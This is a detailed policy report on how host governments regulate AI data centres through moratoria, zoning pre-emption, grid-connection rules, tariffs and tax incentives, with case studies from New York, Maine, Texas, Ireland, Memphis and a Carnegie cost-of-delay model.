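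Business groups and some unions oppose the bill. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State called its mandates "expansive and unworkable", as News From The States reports, while the head of the state's pipe trades union objected only to the loss of construction jobs during the freeze. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order. Assemblyman Gray, a Republican, argues in the New York State Assembly's *Assemblyman Gray Calls on the Governor to Veto A11560* that the work is already under way at the governor's direction.

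As of 2 December 2026, the bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, and had taken no position as of late October, according to Campbell. A Siena University poll in August found two-to-one support for her moratorium, but only 2% of likely voters in an October Quinnipiac poll named AI data centres as their most important issue.

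### Maine's veto and the local pauses

Maine came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature voted to stop permits for data centres above 20 MW until November 2027 while a new council studied them. The freeze would have applied to local governments as well as state agencies, so developers couldn't have gone ahead with only town permits, as some still can in New York.

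| | New York order | New York bill | Maine bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| What it freezes | Discretionary state environmental permits | All new approvals from the state environmental department | State and local approvals |
| When the freeze ends | When the state finishes its study | After one year | November 2027 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor's decision | Vetoed in April 2026 |

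Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project, a data centre planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. In the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed one with that exemption, which lawmakers had rejected. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) noted that supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override her, and the attempt failed the following week. Mills then set up the advisory council by executive order, which allowed the study to proceed without a moratorium.

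Cities and counties have acted much faster than the states. According to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction by August 2026. Most of these measures are pauses while officials write standards, and few are outright bans. Tulsa, Oklahoma, approved a nine-month pause so that its planning office could update its rules. Baltimore County, Maryland, stopped issuing permits until as late as the end of 2026 and told its planning board to report by 1 October, which left at most three months to turn the findings into law.

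Some pauses become bans. Groton, Connecticut, first imposed a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Floor area is easy for a planning office to check, but it's a poor measure of an AI site because a modern rack can draw ten times as much power as an older one of about the same size. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma banned all data centres on its land in March 2026 without first imposing a moratorium. A company that did not disclose its name had reportedly asked the tribal council to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a letter of intent.

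Thousands of local decisions can have a large combined effect. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centers, estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of data center projects in 2025. That total includes delayed projects, so it doesn't measure how much capacity was permanently lost.

### What state legislatures are doing

The number of bills about data centres has risen sharply. Financier Worldwide reports more than 200 across the United States in 2025 and more than 300, in 30 states, in the first six weeks of 2026. In mid-July, *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) still put the year's total at "more than 300", so the two sources are probably counting different things.

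The best evidence on what the bills contain is *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026). In summer 2025, Bernard, who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, reviewed 308 from the previous few years and found that about 98 (32%) created or increased incentives for data centres. In the legislatures sitting in 2026, some of which began work in early 2025, he found 473 bills. Only about 54 (11%) offered incentives, and some of those were meant to reduce harm, for example by encouraging operators to reuse waste heat. Around 420 tried to address, or at least investigate, the problems data centres cause. The 473 bills seem to include 43 in Congress, which would leave about 430 in the states.

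Most bills fail, and the 47 that had passed by the end of July 2026 were all state bills. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut back existing incentives, and twelve included data collection or study. Legislators in 15 states had proposed moratoria by mid-July, according to Long and Webb, but only the bills in Maine and New York passed both chambers.

### When a higher government takes over

Local governments get their zoning powers from their state, which can take those powers back. When a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to regulate something, lawyers call it pre-emption.

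West Virginia's version is unusually broad. A 2025 law, H.B. 2014, applies to "high impact data centers" and microgrid districts (areas with their own power systems) that the state's Secretary of Commerce certifies. State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025) lists the local rules that no longer apply, including zoning, noise and lighting limits, building permits, inspections and licences. West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia's New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025), a critical account, finds that localities keep little beyond certain fees and municipal fire and police protection.

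Without zoning or building permits, a West Virginia county has no vote with which to refuse a project. To certify a microgrid district, the state requires the applicant to show that the district will have a significant and positive economic impact and is necessary to attract at least two businesses, according to the State of West Virginia's *Certified Microgrid Development Program* (2026). Neither requirement covers the site's suitability for its neighbours. State environmental permits still apply, since the exemptions cover only county and municipal rules, but an air permit can't address how a project affects the view from a nearby town.

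Residents near the towns of Thomas and Davis are in this position. A Virginia company plans a data centre there that could cover 10,000 acres, with a 1,000 MW power plant. Conservation West Virginia, a campaign group, complains that the law makes public opposition "powerless". Legislators justified the ban on local rules by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks.

Other states have chosen milder measures. The Regulatory Review describes states that reduce permit requirements, set deadlines for local decisions or restrict the grounds on which a locality may refuse. In South Dakota, by contrast, the same law that covers water use also prohibits the state from pre-empting local limits on data centres.

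The federal government has tried to speed up approvals too. President Trump's July 2025 executive order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, and the infrastructure that serves them. It directs agencies to find or create exclusions from full federal environmental review, speed up permits under clean air and water laws, and offer federal land for suitable projects. But the federal review law applies only to decisions by federal agencies, and a data centre on private land may not need a federal decision. The order also can't grant local zoning permission, so a county can still block a project on private land unless its state has intervened.

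The US administration's National Policy Framework for AI calls for faster construction of AI infrastructure and asks Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. A related order from December 2025 exempts data centre laws from the proposed pre-emption. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that the order also tells agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, without exempting data centre laws from that provision. It is therefore uncertain whether a state with a data centre moratorium could lose federal money.

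### Singapore's pause and competition

Singapore, where land and electricity are scarce, stopped approving new data centres in 2019. After lifting the pause in 2022, the government announced a limited amount of capacity and invited companies to compete for it, rather than going back to judging applications as they came in. Officials compared the proposals on energy efficiency and what they would contribute to the economy. In July 2023 they chose four of more than 20 proposals, with about 80 MW between them. The winners were Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS and a joint bid by AirTrunk and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

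Singapore decides on a total first and then picks the best projects, so it can refuse an acceptable data centre because another is better. An American county with a special permit process judges each project on its own site, and may have to approve the next ten if they meet the same standard. Few host governments could easily copy Singapore's approach, since it requires one authority to control both the land and the power. Singapore also had a neighbour with plenty of room, and some of the demand it turned away went across the strait to Johor, where Singapore's rules don't apply.

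### Are moratoria a good idea?

The basic case for a moratorium is that officials need time to write a zoning code. This takes months, and if applications stay open, developers can rush to get approval under the old rules. AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, recommends a moratorium of at least 180 days so that residents can find out what is happening and take part.

The AI Now Institute also argues for action by whole states. Its *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* warns that a city or county pause may push projects into an adjacent area with weaker protections, while the effect on electricity bills still spreads across the region. The institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line. Projects could leave New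 York in the same way, so the institute also wants a federal moratorium.

The main objection to moratoria is that stopping construction isn't the same as overseeing it. Turner Lee and West make this case in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and stress the need to hold companies accountable as moratoria spread. The libertarian Cato Institute calls moratoria a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that would leave the underlying problems unsolved. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues similarly from the left that blocking construction is a tempting shortcut that doesn't give the public any say in how AI develops.

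Supporters can reply that most of these moratoria are meant to produce the oversight that Brookings asks for. New York's order requires a study, and many local pauses exist so that planners can write standards. New York's bill would also make officials collect figures that no state agency seems to have in one place, such as how much water each data centre takes and returns and how much public money it receives. This reply is strong when a pause comes with a definite task and enough time to finish it, but weak when a council stops issuing permits and hopes the problem will look easier in six months. Even a well-run study of future sites does little to oversee those already running.

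Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, raised another objection when he told reporters that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". He was talking about a national pause, and his argument is much weaker against a local one. If a project moves from one county to the next, the United States loses some time but probably not the computing. To have the same effect as a national pause, local pauses would have to become so common that developers ran out of other places to build. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist whose firm works on AI, said the industry's real worry about New York was "the precedent".

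### What siting rules leave out

None of these rules determine who may use the chips or for what. New York's order defines a data centre by its power use and the presence of computing equipment, so it treats a site that trains AI models the same as one that stores bank records. The legislature's bill would require a detailed report, including noise measurements at intervals up to half a mile from each site and the amount of electronic waste by type, but not a list of tenants.

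Other states have the same gap as New York. Bernard found that fears about AI itself motivate many data centre opponents but are almost entirely absent from state bills. The clearest exception is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would stop data centre construction nationwide until Congress passes AI legislation that includes a government review of AI products before release, using control over construction to force a decision on AI regulation. The bill is unlikely to pass soon, and it wouldn't let counties decide what runs in their local data centres.

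A county would struggle to write such a rule itself. American courts generally expect zoning to regulate how land is used, regardless of who owns it, and permit conditions have to relate to the project's effects on the area. A limit on generator noise easily meets that requirement, but a ban on training a particular kind of AI model probably wouldn't, because the kind of model doesn't change how the site affects its neighbours. After a site is approved, the operator can also replace its chips with much faster ones without a new planning decision, as long as the building, power, water and noise stay within the permit.

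## How do governments use electricity rules to control clusters?

Regulators call a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city a large load, meaning a customer big enough for special connection rules. To connect it, someone has to check that the grid can carry the extra demand, then build and pay for whatever is missing. Host governments regulate most of these steps, so they can delay a project, attach conditions or refuse it power even after a county has approved the building.

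### How a large load gets connected

The details vary by country, but a developer usually goes through these steps:

1. The developer applies to the local utility, stating the site, the power it wants and the date it wants it.
2. Engineers simulate the grid with the new site attached to see which lines and transformers would overload.
3. The project waits in a queue, because each study has to allow for the projects ahead of it.
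4. The utility lists the upgrades the site needs, with their cost and likely completion dates.
5. The two sides sign a contract that reserves a number of megawatts and settles who pays if the site uses less.
6. The utility switches the site on, often in stages over several years.

For the largest sites, the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand across the network, carries out or checks the study. A public regulator approves the rules and prices.

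The grid connection is often a host government's strongest source of leverage. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a developer building outside city limits may never need a vote from local officials, but it will almost always want grid power. Delays are expensive because the developer earns nothing from chips it can't power. The connection also provides leverage after the site opens, because the utility can reduce the site's power supply (curtailment).

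Governments can also use grid access to get information about data centres. In August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the grid. He warned that projects could lose access if they didn't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Finances matter to a utility that might be left with unpaid bills, but water use has little to do with connecting to the grid.

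This control is limited because American utilities generally have a duty to serve any customer who meets the published terms. A regulator can make those terms strict, but it would struggle to refuse a site because of who rents the chips.

### Speculative and duplicate applications

Joining the queue for a grid connection costs very little compared with building a data centre. A developer planning one campus may apply in several places and build wherever it first gets approval. A speculator with no customer may apply in the hope of selling the land with a grid connection. Engineers include all these requests in their studies, so when a large project drops out, they may have to redo the work for the projects behind it. Worse, the utility may already have built a line that nobody will use.

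Texas is the extreme case, with requests to connect 438 GW of large loads waiting in June (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). The queue had grown to 474 GW by August, about 90% of it for data centres, according to the technology blog Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). The state's record demand, set on 22 July 2026, is 91.1 GW.

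Governments ask developers seeking a grid connection for money, proof that the project is real, and details of their other applications. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6), enacted in June 2025, requires the state's Public Utility Commission to write such standards for new or expanded sites above 75 MW. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that they own or lease the land, and make a financial commitment towards the transmission lines they need. They must also tell the utility about any similar request in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one.

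Texas's disclosure rule covers only applications within the state, so a developer who has also applied in Ohio and Virginia for the same campus doesn't have to mention those applications. Developers can also anonymise commercially sensitive details, and the utility may share what it learns only with the commission and the grid operator.

The commission ended up adopting weaker financial terms than it had first proposed. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that it dropped a non-refundable fee and extended the deadlines. Novaknown gives the figures:

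| | Draft, March 2026 | Final rule, 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable fee | $50,000 per MW | None |
| First study | Fee rises with the size of the site | Flat $100,000 |
| Delay before the utility must report unused capacity | 6 months | 24 months |
| Security returned to the customer when capacity goes unused | 20% | Whatever remains after unpaid bills |

Under the draft, a 1 GW campus would have paid $50 million, not counting study or construction costs. Under the final rule, it pays $100,000 for the study ($100 per megawatt) and can hold reserved power for two years past its schedule before the grid operator is told. The commission was supposed to both support business and avoid stranded costs under the law, and the final rule favours business.

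Stricter financial terms can quickly shrink the queue of data centres requesting power. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a new tariff, or price schedule, for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the missing 17 GW may have been real projects that moved to a cheaper state, but many were probably never going to be built.

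### The Texas audit and emergency cuts

Texas has also changed how it studies connection requests. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, used to study projects one at a time. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) explains that ERCOT now has more than 1,800 projects in its queue and is studying them in groups, the first of which is called Batch Zero. Abbott's order gave priority to checking the Batch Zero projects, and no data centre can get approval to connect until the audit is finished. This is in effect a statewide pause, although Texas has no moratorium law.

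The audit is narrower than the governor's announcement suggested. It covers the 250 to 300 projects in Batch Zero, which total about 200 GW of demand, and leaves out more than half the queue by gigawatts. ERCOT aimed to finish by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026). *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (The Energy Mag, 2026) gives autumn 2027 as the date for the batch's final transmission plan, so projects that pass will still have a long wait.

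SB 6 gives Texas several ways to reduce a running site's demand. ERCOT can pay sites of 75 MW or more to cut back before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. During an emergency, if the market's other reserves run out, ERCOT can have the utility order a site with large backup generators to start them or use less power. As a last resort, utilities cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. Most sites that connect at transmission voltage after 2025 must have a plan and any equipment needed for the utility to include them in those cuts.

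A forced power cut would interrupt a training run, but the developer could normally resume from the last saved copy. The law allows forced cuts to protect the grid, but it doesn't let officials switch off a cluster because they object to what it is computing.

### Ireland's policy and special tariffs

Ireland requires large new data centres to provide their own power supply. Data centres already use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced that unofficial freeze with a connection policy. A large new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match the power it requests from the grid. This generation or storage must take part in the wholesale market, so it can help supply the country when power is short. After a six-year transition,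 the data centre must also cover 80% of its annual demand with new Irish renewable power.

This approach protects the grid better than a deposit, which can pay for a new line but can't produce electricity on a cold, windless evening. It also makes data centres more expensive, and the cheapest way to comply will often be to build a gas plant.

Under special tariffs, the utility generates the power, and the terms are designed to make the customer pay for it. Virginia's regulator has approved one, starting in January 2027, for Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia. Customers of 25 MW or more will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity and 60% of the generating capacity they reserve.

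| | Applies to | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 6 | New or expanded sites above 75 MW | Disclosure, fees, security and emergency cuts | In force; new data centre approvals paused in August for the audit |
| Irish connection policy | Large new data centres | Generation or storage to match demand | In force |
| AEP Ohio tariff | New data centres above 25 MW | Minimum payment of 85% for up to 12 years | In force |
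| Dominion tariff, Virginia | Customers of 25 MW or more | Minimum payments for 14 years | Starts January 2027 |
| US federal orders | Regional grid operators outside most of Texas | Fix the connection rules or justify them | Proposals filed in November |

### Federal action and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while the states regulate sales to final customers, including data centres. Texas is mostly outside FERC's reach because its main grid has few links to neighbouring grids. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to take charge of connecting large loads to the interstate transmission system, a job the states had largely handled.

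FERC's June 2026 response stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. The agency left the job with the regional grid operators and ordered them to improve their rules. Tamborrino and Kirkland (2026), in *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*, add that the operators must show they can stop utilities and AI companies from shifting infrastructure costs to ordinary customers. If the operators fail, FERC will write the solutions itself. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, quotes Commissioner David LaCerte as saying, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty."

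The grid operators filed their proposals in November. PJM, whose region includes Northern Virginia, wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for customers who bring their own generating capacity.

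The White House had already tried a quicker approach. On 4 March 2026 President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, signed by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) reports that the companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centres and to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. They also agreed to work with grid operators on backup power for emergencies.

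The pledge has no enforcement mechanism because it is a voluntary promise to the White House, which doesn't set electricity rates. State regulators and FERC set them, but they can't fine a company for breaking a promise that isn't in a tariff, contract or rule. A household that ends up paying for a data centre's power line can't use the pledge to get its money back. The pledge also doesn't bind companies that didn't sign, including many of the developers that build sites for the signatories to rent. Regulators could make it enforceable by writing its terms into their tariffs, as Ohio and Virginia have partly done.

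### Who pays for an upgrade

SB Energy and SoftBank plan 10 GW of data centres at Portsmouth, Ohio, and SB Energy has committed to pay for the project's $4.2 billion of new transmission infrastructure, according to Data Center Frontier. At the same ratio, a 1 GW data centre would need $420 million of transmission infrastructure.

Suppose the utility borrows that money and recovers it, with interest and profit, at $42 million a year for 20 years. Its other customers have a peak demand of 9,000 MW, half of it from 3 million households. How much they pay depends on who the regulator charges and on whether the data centre ever opens.

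| Who pays | If the data centre draws all 1,000 MW | If it never draws any power |
|---|---|---|
| All customers, by share of peak demand | Data centre $4.2 million a year; others $37.8 million | Others $42 million a year |
| The data centre, through charges on the power it draws | Data centre $42 million a year | Others $42 million a year |
| The data centre, with an 85% minimum payment for 12 years | Data centre $42 million a year | Data centre $35.7 million a year for 12 years; others the rest |
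| The data centre, in advance | Data centre $420 million at the start | The same |

If all customers share the cost, each household pays about $6.30 a year while the data centre is running and $7 if it never opens. That is small for one site, but Northern Virginia has many. Charging the data centre for the power it draws looks fairer, but this collects nothing if the site draws no power.

The minimum payment recovers about $428 million over 12 years, which is more than the upgrade cost to build but only about half of what the utility collects over 20 years. The utility also receives this money only if the customer can still pay. Developers often set up a separate company for each site, and if that company goes bankrupt, the contract may be worth little without a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company. Payment in advance avoids this problem. The utility may also be able to use the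 line for another customer.

These arrangements don't address the price of electricity itself. If a cluster adds demand faster than anyone builds power plants, wholesale prices can rise for every customer in the region, even when the data centres' operators have paid for all their own wires.

Large data centres in Texas pay for the wires that connect them, but in August 2026 the state had not yet decided whether they must also pay directly for work on the wider grid, according to *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026). Texas divides much of its transmission cost according to demand in four short intervals a year, at the summer peaks, so a data centre that runs its own generators then can avoid a large part of the bill. SB 6 ordered a review of this method.

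### How much can regional grids take?

Chen and colleagues estimated where the pressure on power systems will be greatest in 2030. They had a language model predict where Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple were likely to expand, based on the same documents they used to rank siting factors. They then estimated each site's electricity use from its number of chips, the power each chip draws, how heavily and how long the chips run, and the overhead for cooling. They forecast that the six companies' data centres will use between 239 and 295 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 118 in 2024.

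To compare regions, the researchers divided each region's expected data centre demand by its expected electricity supply. They call the result the Power Stress Index and treat anything above 0.25 as a sign of strain.

| Region | Power Stress Index in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | Nearly 0.5 |
| Oregon | Above 0.25 |
| Virginia, Nebraska, Washington | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Texas, Japan, Australia | Below 0.10 |

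Ireland's position at the top fits its strict connection policy. The rest of the ranking is less certain. The model assigns a region a higher chance of new sites when companies write about it positively, which may be a poor guide to what they will build. The researchers also assume that consumption at existing sites grows by 10% a year. By 2030 this adds about 91 terawatt-hours, at least half of the increase they forecast.

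The index also compares demand and supply over a whole year, so it can miss a shortage on a hot afternoon or an overloaded line. It doesn't account for imports, and Virginia gets much of its power from other states. The forecast for Texas looks too low. If only a tenth of the 200 GW in the audit is built and runs at 70% of capacity, it will use about 123 terawatt-hours a year, or around a fifth of what the state generates now.

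The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about double the 2025 figure, and that AI sites will account for around three quarters of the growth. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and that some will never be built. The IEA lists slow grid connections among the main limits on growth, along with shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

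A region can have plenty of electricity over the year and still be unable to connect everyone who asks. Because connections are scarce, developers value them and have a good reason to find another source of power.

### When a site makes its own power

Behind-the-meter power is electricity generated on site that doesn't pass through the public grid. It weakens a government's control through electricity rules when a site can start, or keep running, without the grid. But an Irish data centre with its own gas plant still needs a grid connection and has to follow the regulator's terms.

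According to the American Public Power Association, a Texas site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's connection process, though it may still have to register with the state. The state then gets no connection study or deposit, and it cannot cut the site's supply in an emergency. Such a site puts no direct strain on the grid, but it may burn a lot of gas.

Texas has kept more control over data centres that set up next to an existing power plant, since these could take electricity that other customers rely on. Under SB 6, ERCOT has 120 days to study such a plan, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the plan goes ahead without conditions. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that in July 2026 the commission let an AI data centre set up beside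 a wind farm on condition that it cuts its demand quickly during grid emergencies.

The best-known case of a company that did not wait for grid power is xAI, now SpaceXAI, which turned an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into its first Colossus data centre within a few months in 2024. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the region, requires its board's approval for loads above 100 MW. The board approved 150 MW for xAI in November 2024, but the site was already running. The company had brought in gas turbines on trailers, eventually as many as 35, with a combined capacity of more than 400 MW.

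The turbines had no air pollution permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues these permits locally, said temporary turbines didn't need one if they stayed for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the site, argued that federal clean air law has no such exemption for turbines of this kind. In June 2025 it gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

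On 2 July 2025, about two weeks after the notice, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW, valid until January 2027. Community groups appealed to the local air pollution board. Because the law requires 60 days' notice before this kind of lawsuit, no court had ruled on the turbines when the county issued the permit. By then, they had been running for about a year.

A county health department was thus the main check on one of the largest AI clusters in the world, and it could regulate the turbines' exhaust but not the cluster's demand for power. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state regulator also let temporary units run for up to a year without a permit. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on gas turbines, clarifying that being portable does not by itself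 exempt large units from air permits.

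## How much can a host government demand before developers go elsewhere?

Developers can often build elsewhere, so how much a host government can demand depends on how much better its site is than the developer's next choice. A county with spare grid capacity and no rival nearby can ask for a lot, but if ten similar counties want the same project, each can ask for very little, even though the data centre would make plenty of money in any of them.

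### How a host's leverage changes

Developers can easily leave before construction starts. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers seek permits for several sites at once, and that other firms often do this work and then sell the approved site to a technology company. A county may therefore be bargaining with a company that will be gone before the data centre opens. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* describes an often secretive selection process in which states and localities compete against each other. Officials rush to settle power, permits and tax breaks, and leave community benefits until the end.

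Once a data centre is built, the developer can't move the halls, the substation or the grid connection, so bargaining power shifts to the host government as the developer spends its money. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain. For AI data centres, this shift comes late because the chips, the most expensive part, usually arrive at the end of construction. The operator also replaces the chips every few years and could install the new ones in another country.

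Developers try to protect themselves against later demands with long-term tax deals. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* reports that the Texas sales tax exemption for large projects lasts 10 to 15 years. India has promised foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday. A host's best opportunity to demand more may come when a developer wants to expand a campus, because the developer has already spent heavily there and needs another approval.

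### What a delay costs the developer

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment that estimates the cost of these choices. It covers a hypothetical 100 MW data centre, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the UK and the United States. For each country, the researchers estimate the opening date and the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. They average two versions of the project, one that waits for a grid connection and one that runs on its own gas generators until it is connected.

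The site earns money by renting out its chips, at first for $10 an hour each and then for less as newer chips appear. The researchers assume that 70% of the capacity is in use and that the operator replaces the chips every four years. They add up 12 years of income minus costs, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end. Because money that arrives later is worth less, they discount it by about 6% a year. They value the American site at roughly $10 billion.

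The table shows how much of this value the developer would lose from each change on its own.

| Change to the US site | Loss (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity prices double | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| Electricity prices rise by half | 221 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
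| Loss of upfront tax deductions for equipment | 61 |

Discounting alone explains most of the cost of a delay. At 6% a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $570 million less today, which is close to the model's figure. The researchers list falling behind competitors as a further reason for companies that train their own AI models to hurry. By the model's estimate, a full year's delay from New York's pause costs a project more than losing typical state tax incentives would.

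A host is unlikely to make such a site unprofitable. If the effects add up, a year's delay, doubled electricity prices and the loss of state tax incentives would together cost about $1.3 billion, leaving a site worth nearly $9 billion. But a host can easily make its site less valuable than the next-best one. In the model, the UAE site is worth 3.5% more than the American one, or about $350 million, so the UAE could impose conditions costing up to that amount before the American site became the better choice. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

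### How quickly countries get sites running

The researchers also estimated time to power, meaning how long a project takes to get from approval to running chips.

| Country | Estimated months | Researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22, before any delay from the war with Iran | Moderate to low |
| United States | 24 | Moderate to high |
| UK | 34 | Moderate to low |
| South Korea | 40 | Moderate to low |
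| Germany | 42 | Moderate to low |

Most of the other countries take two to three years. These times are measured from when a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of power, so a country with slow permitting can look faster than it is. The American figure is for a favourable location such as Texas. It is based on 20 projects that Epoch AI tracks, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because grid queues have grown and the sample may over-represent unusually fast projects. The UAE figure is based largely on a forecast for one unfinished site.

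Phillips-Robins and colleagues illustrate differences in speed by comparing OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with the EU's AI gigafactories, a programme to help fund large computing sites. On 11 January 2025, Abilene's operator, Crusoe, applied for a permit to run ten gas turbines, and it received the permit 11 days later. The site got its first Nvidia chips that June, the same month the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in the gigafactories. By December, Abilene had as many chips running as the Commission had planned for each gigafactory.

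The Commission opened its formal call for bids on 30 July 2026 and wants the sites operational by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That would be more than three years after it announced the programme. The EU and its member states hope to provide over €10 billion and attract another €20 billion in private money, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion is committed so far, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026).

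This comparison is a bit unfair to Europe. Abilene had private money and a customer, while the Commission has to find public funding and choose among bidders. Companies can also build in Europe without the programme. Mistral, a French AI developer, invested billions in sites in Sweden and France in early 2026 while the Commission was still preparing its call.

### Trading tax breaks for time

If an American state ended its tax incentives but got a site running six months sooner, the developer would lose $338 million in tax relief and gain $353 million from the earlier start. The developer would be about as well off, and the state would keep the tax revenue.

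This calculation assumes that a gain in time is worth what an equal delay costs. The only speed-up the researchers report for the United States is nine months, which is enough to overcome the UAE's 3.5% lead. Nine months must therefore be worth at least about $350 million, enough to cover the lost incentives, but six months might not be worth that much.

The six-month figure may also be too high because the model discounts money in whole years, so even a short delay can move billions of dollars of chip purchases into the next year. Half the cost of a one-year delay is only about $272 million. At that rate, the state would need to save the developer about seven and a half months.

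The harder problem is delivering the promised time savings, because a state may control the tax incentives while a county controls the zoning and a utility controls the grid connection. In Northern Virginia, where a new data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, a faster zoning vote does little to help unless the site has its own power. Developers can also rely more on a tax exemption already in law than on a promise that officials will act quickly.

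The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what oversight costs. Suppose a host required an independent audit of who uses the site, at an assumed cost of $5 million a year. Over 12 years, discounted at 6%, this would cost the developer about $42 million, or slightly less than one month's delay. Losing customers would cost much more. The researchers find that 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%, so an audit that drove away 5% of revenue could cost around $850 million. A host can probably require expensive paperwork without driving developers away, but it has to be careful with confidential information about tenants.

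### How far to trust the model

The researchers used mostly public data, but much of the important information is private. Their revenue estimates are the weakest part of the analysis because they assumed that a chip earns the same everywhere. When they checked cloud prices for an older generation of chips, South Korea's were 23% higher than elsewhere. If that held for the whole site, the extra revenue would easily outweigh the cost of South Korea's slow construction. A host whose market developers need can therefore demand more than its place in the ranking suggests.

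The cost of delay also depends on how the developer finances the site. The 6% discount rate suits a big technology company that builds with its own cash. A smaller company that borrows at a high interest rate would lose a larger share of the site's value by waiting.

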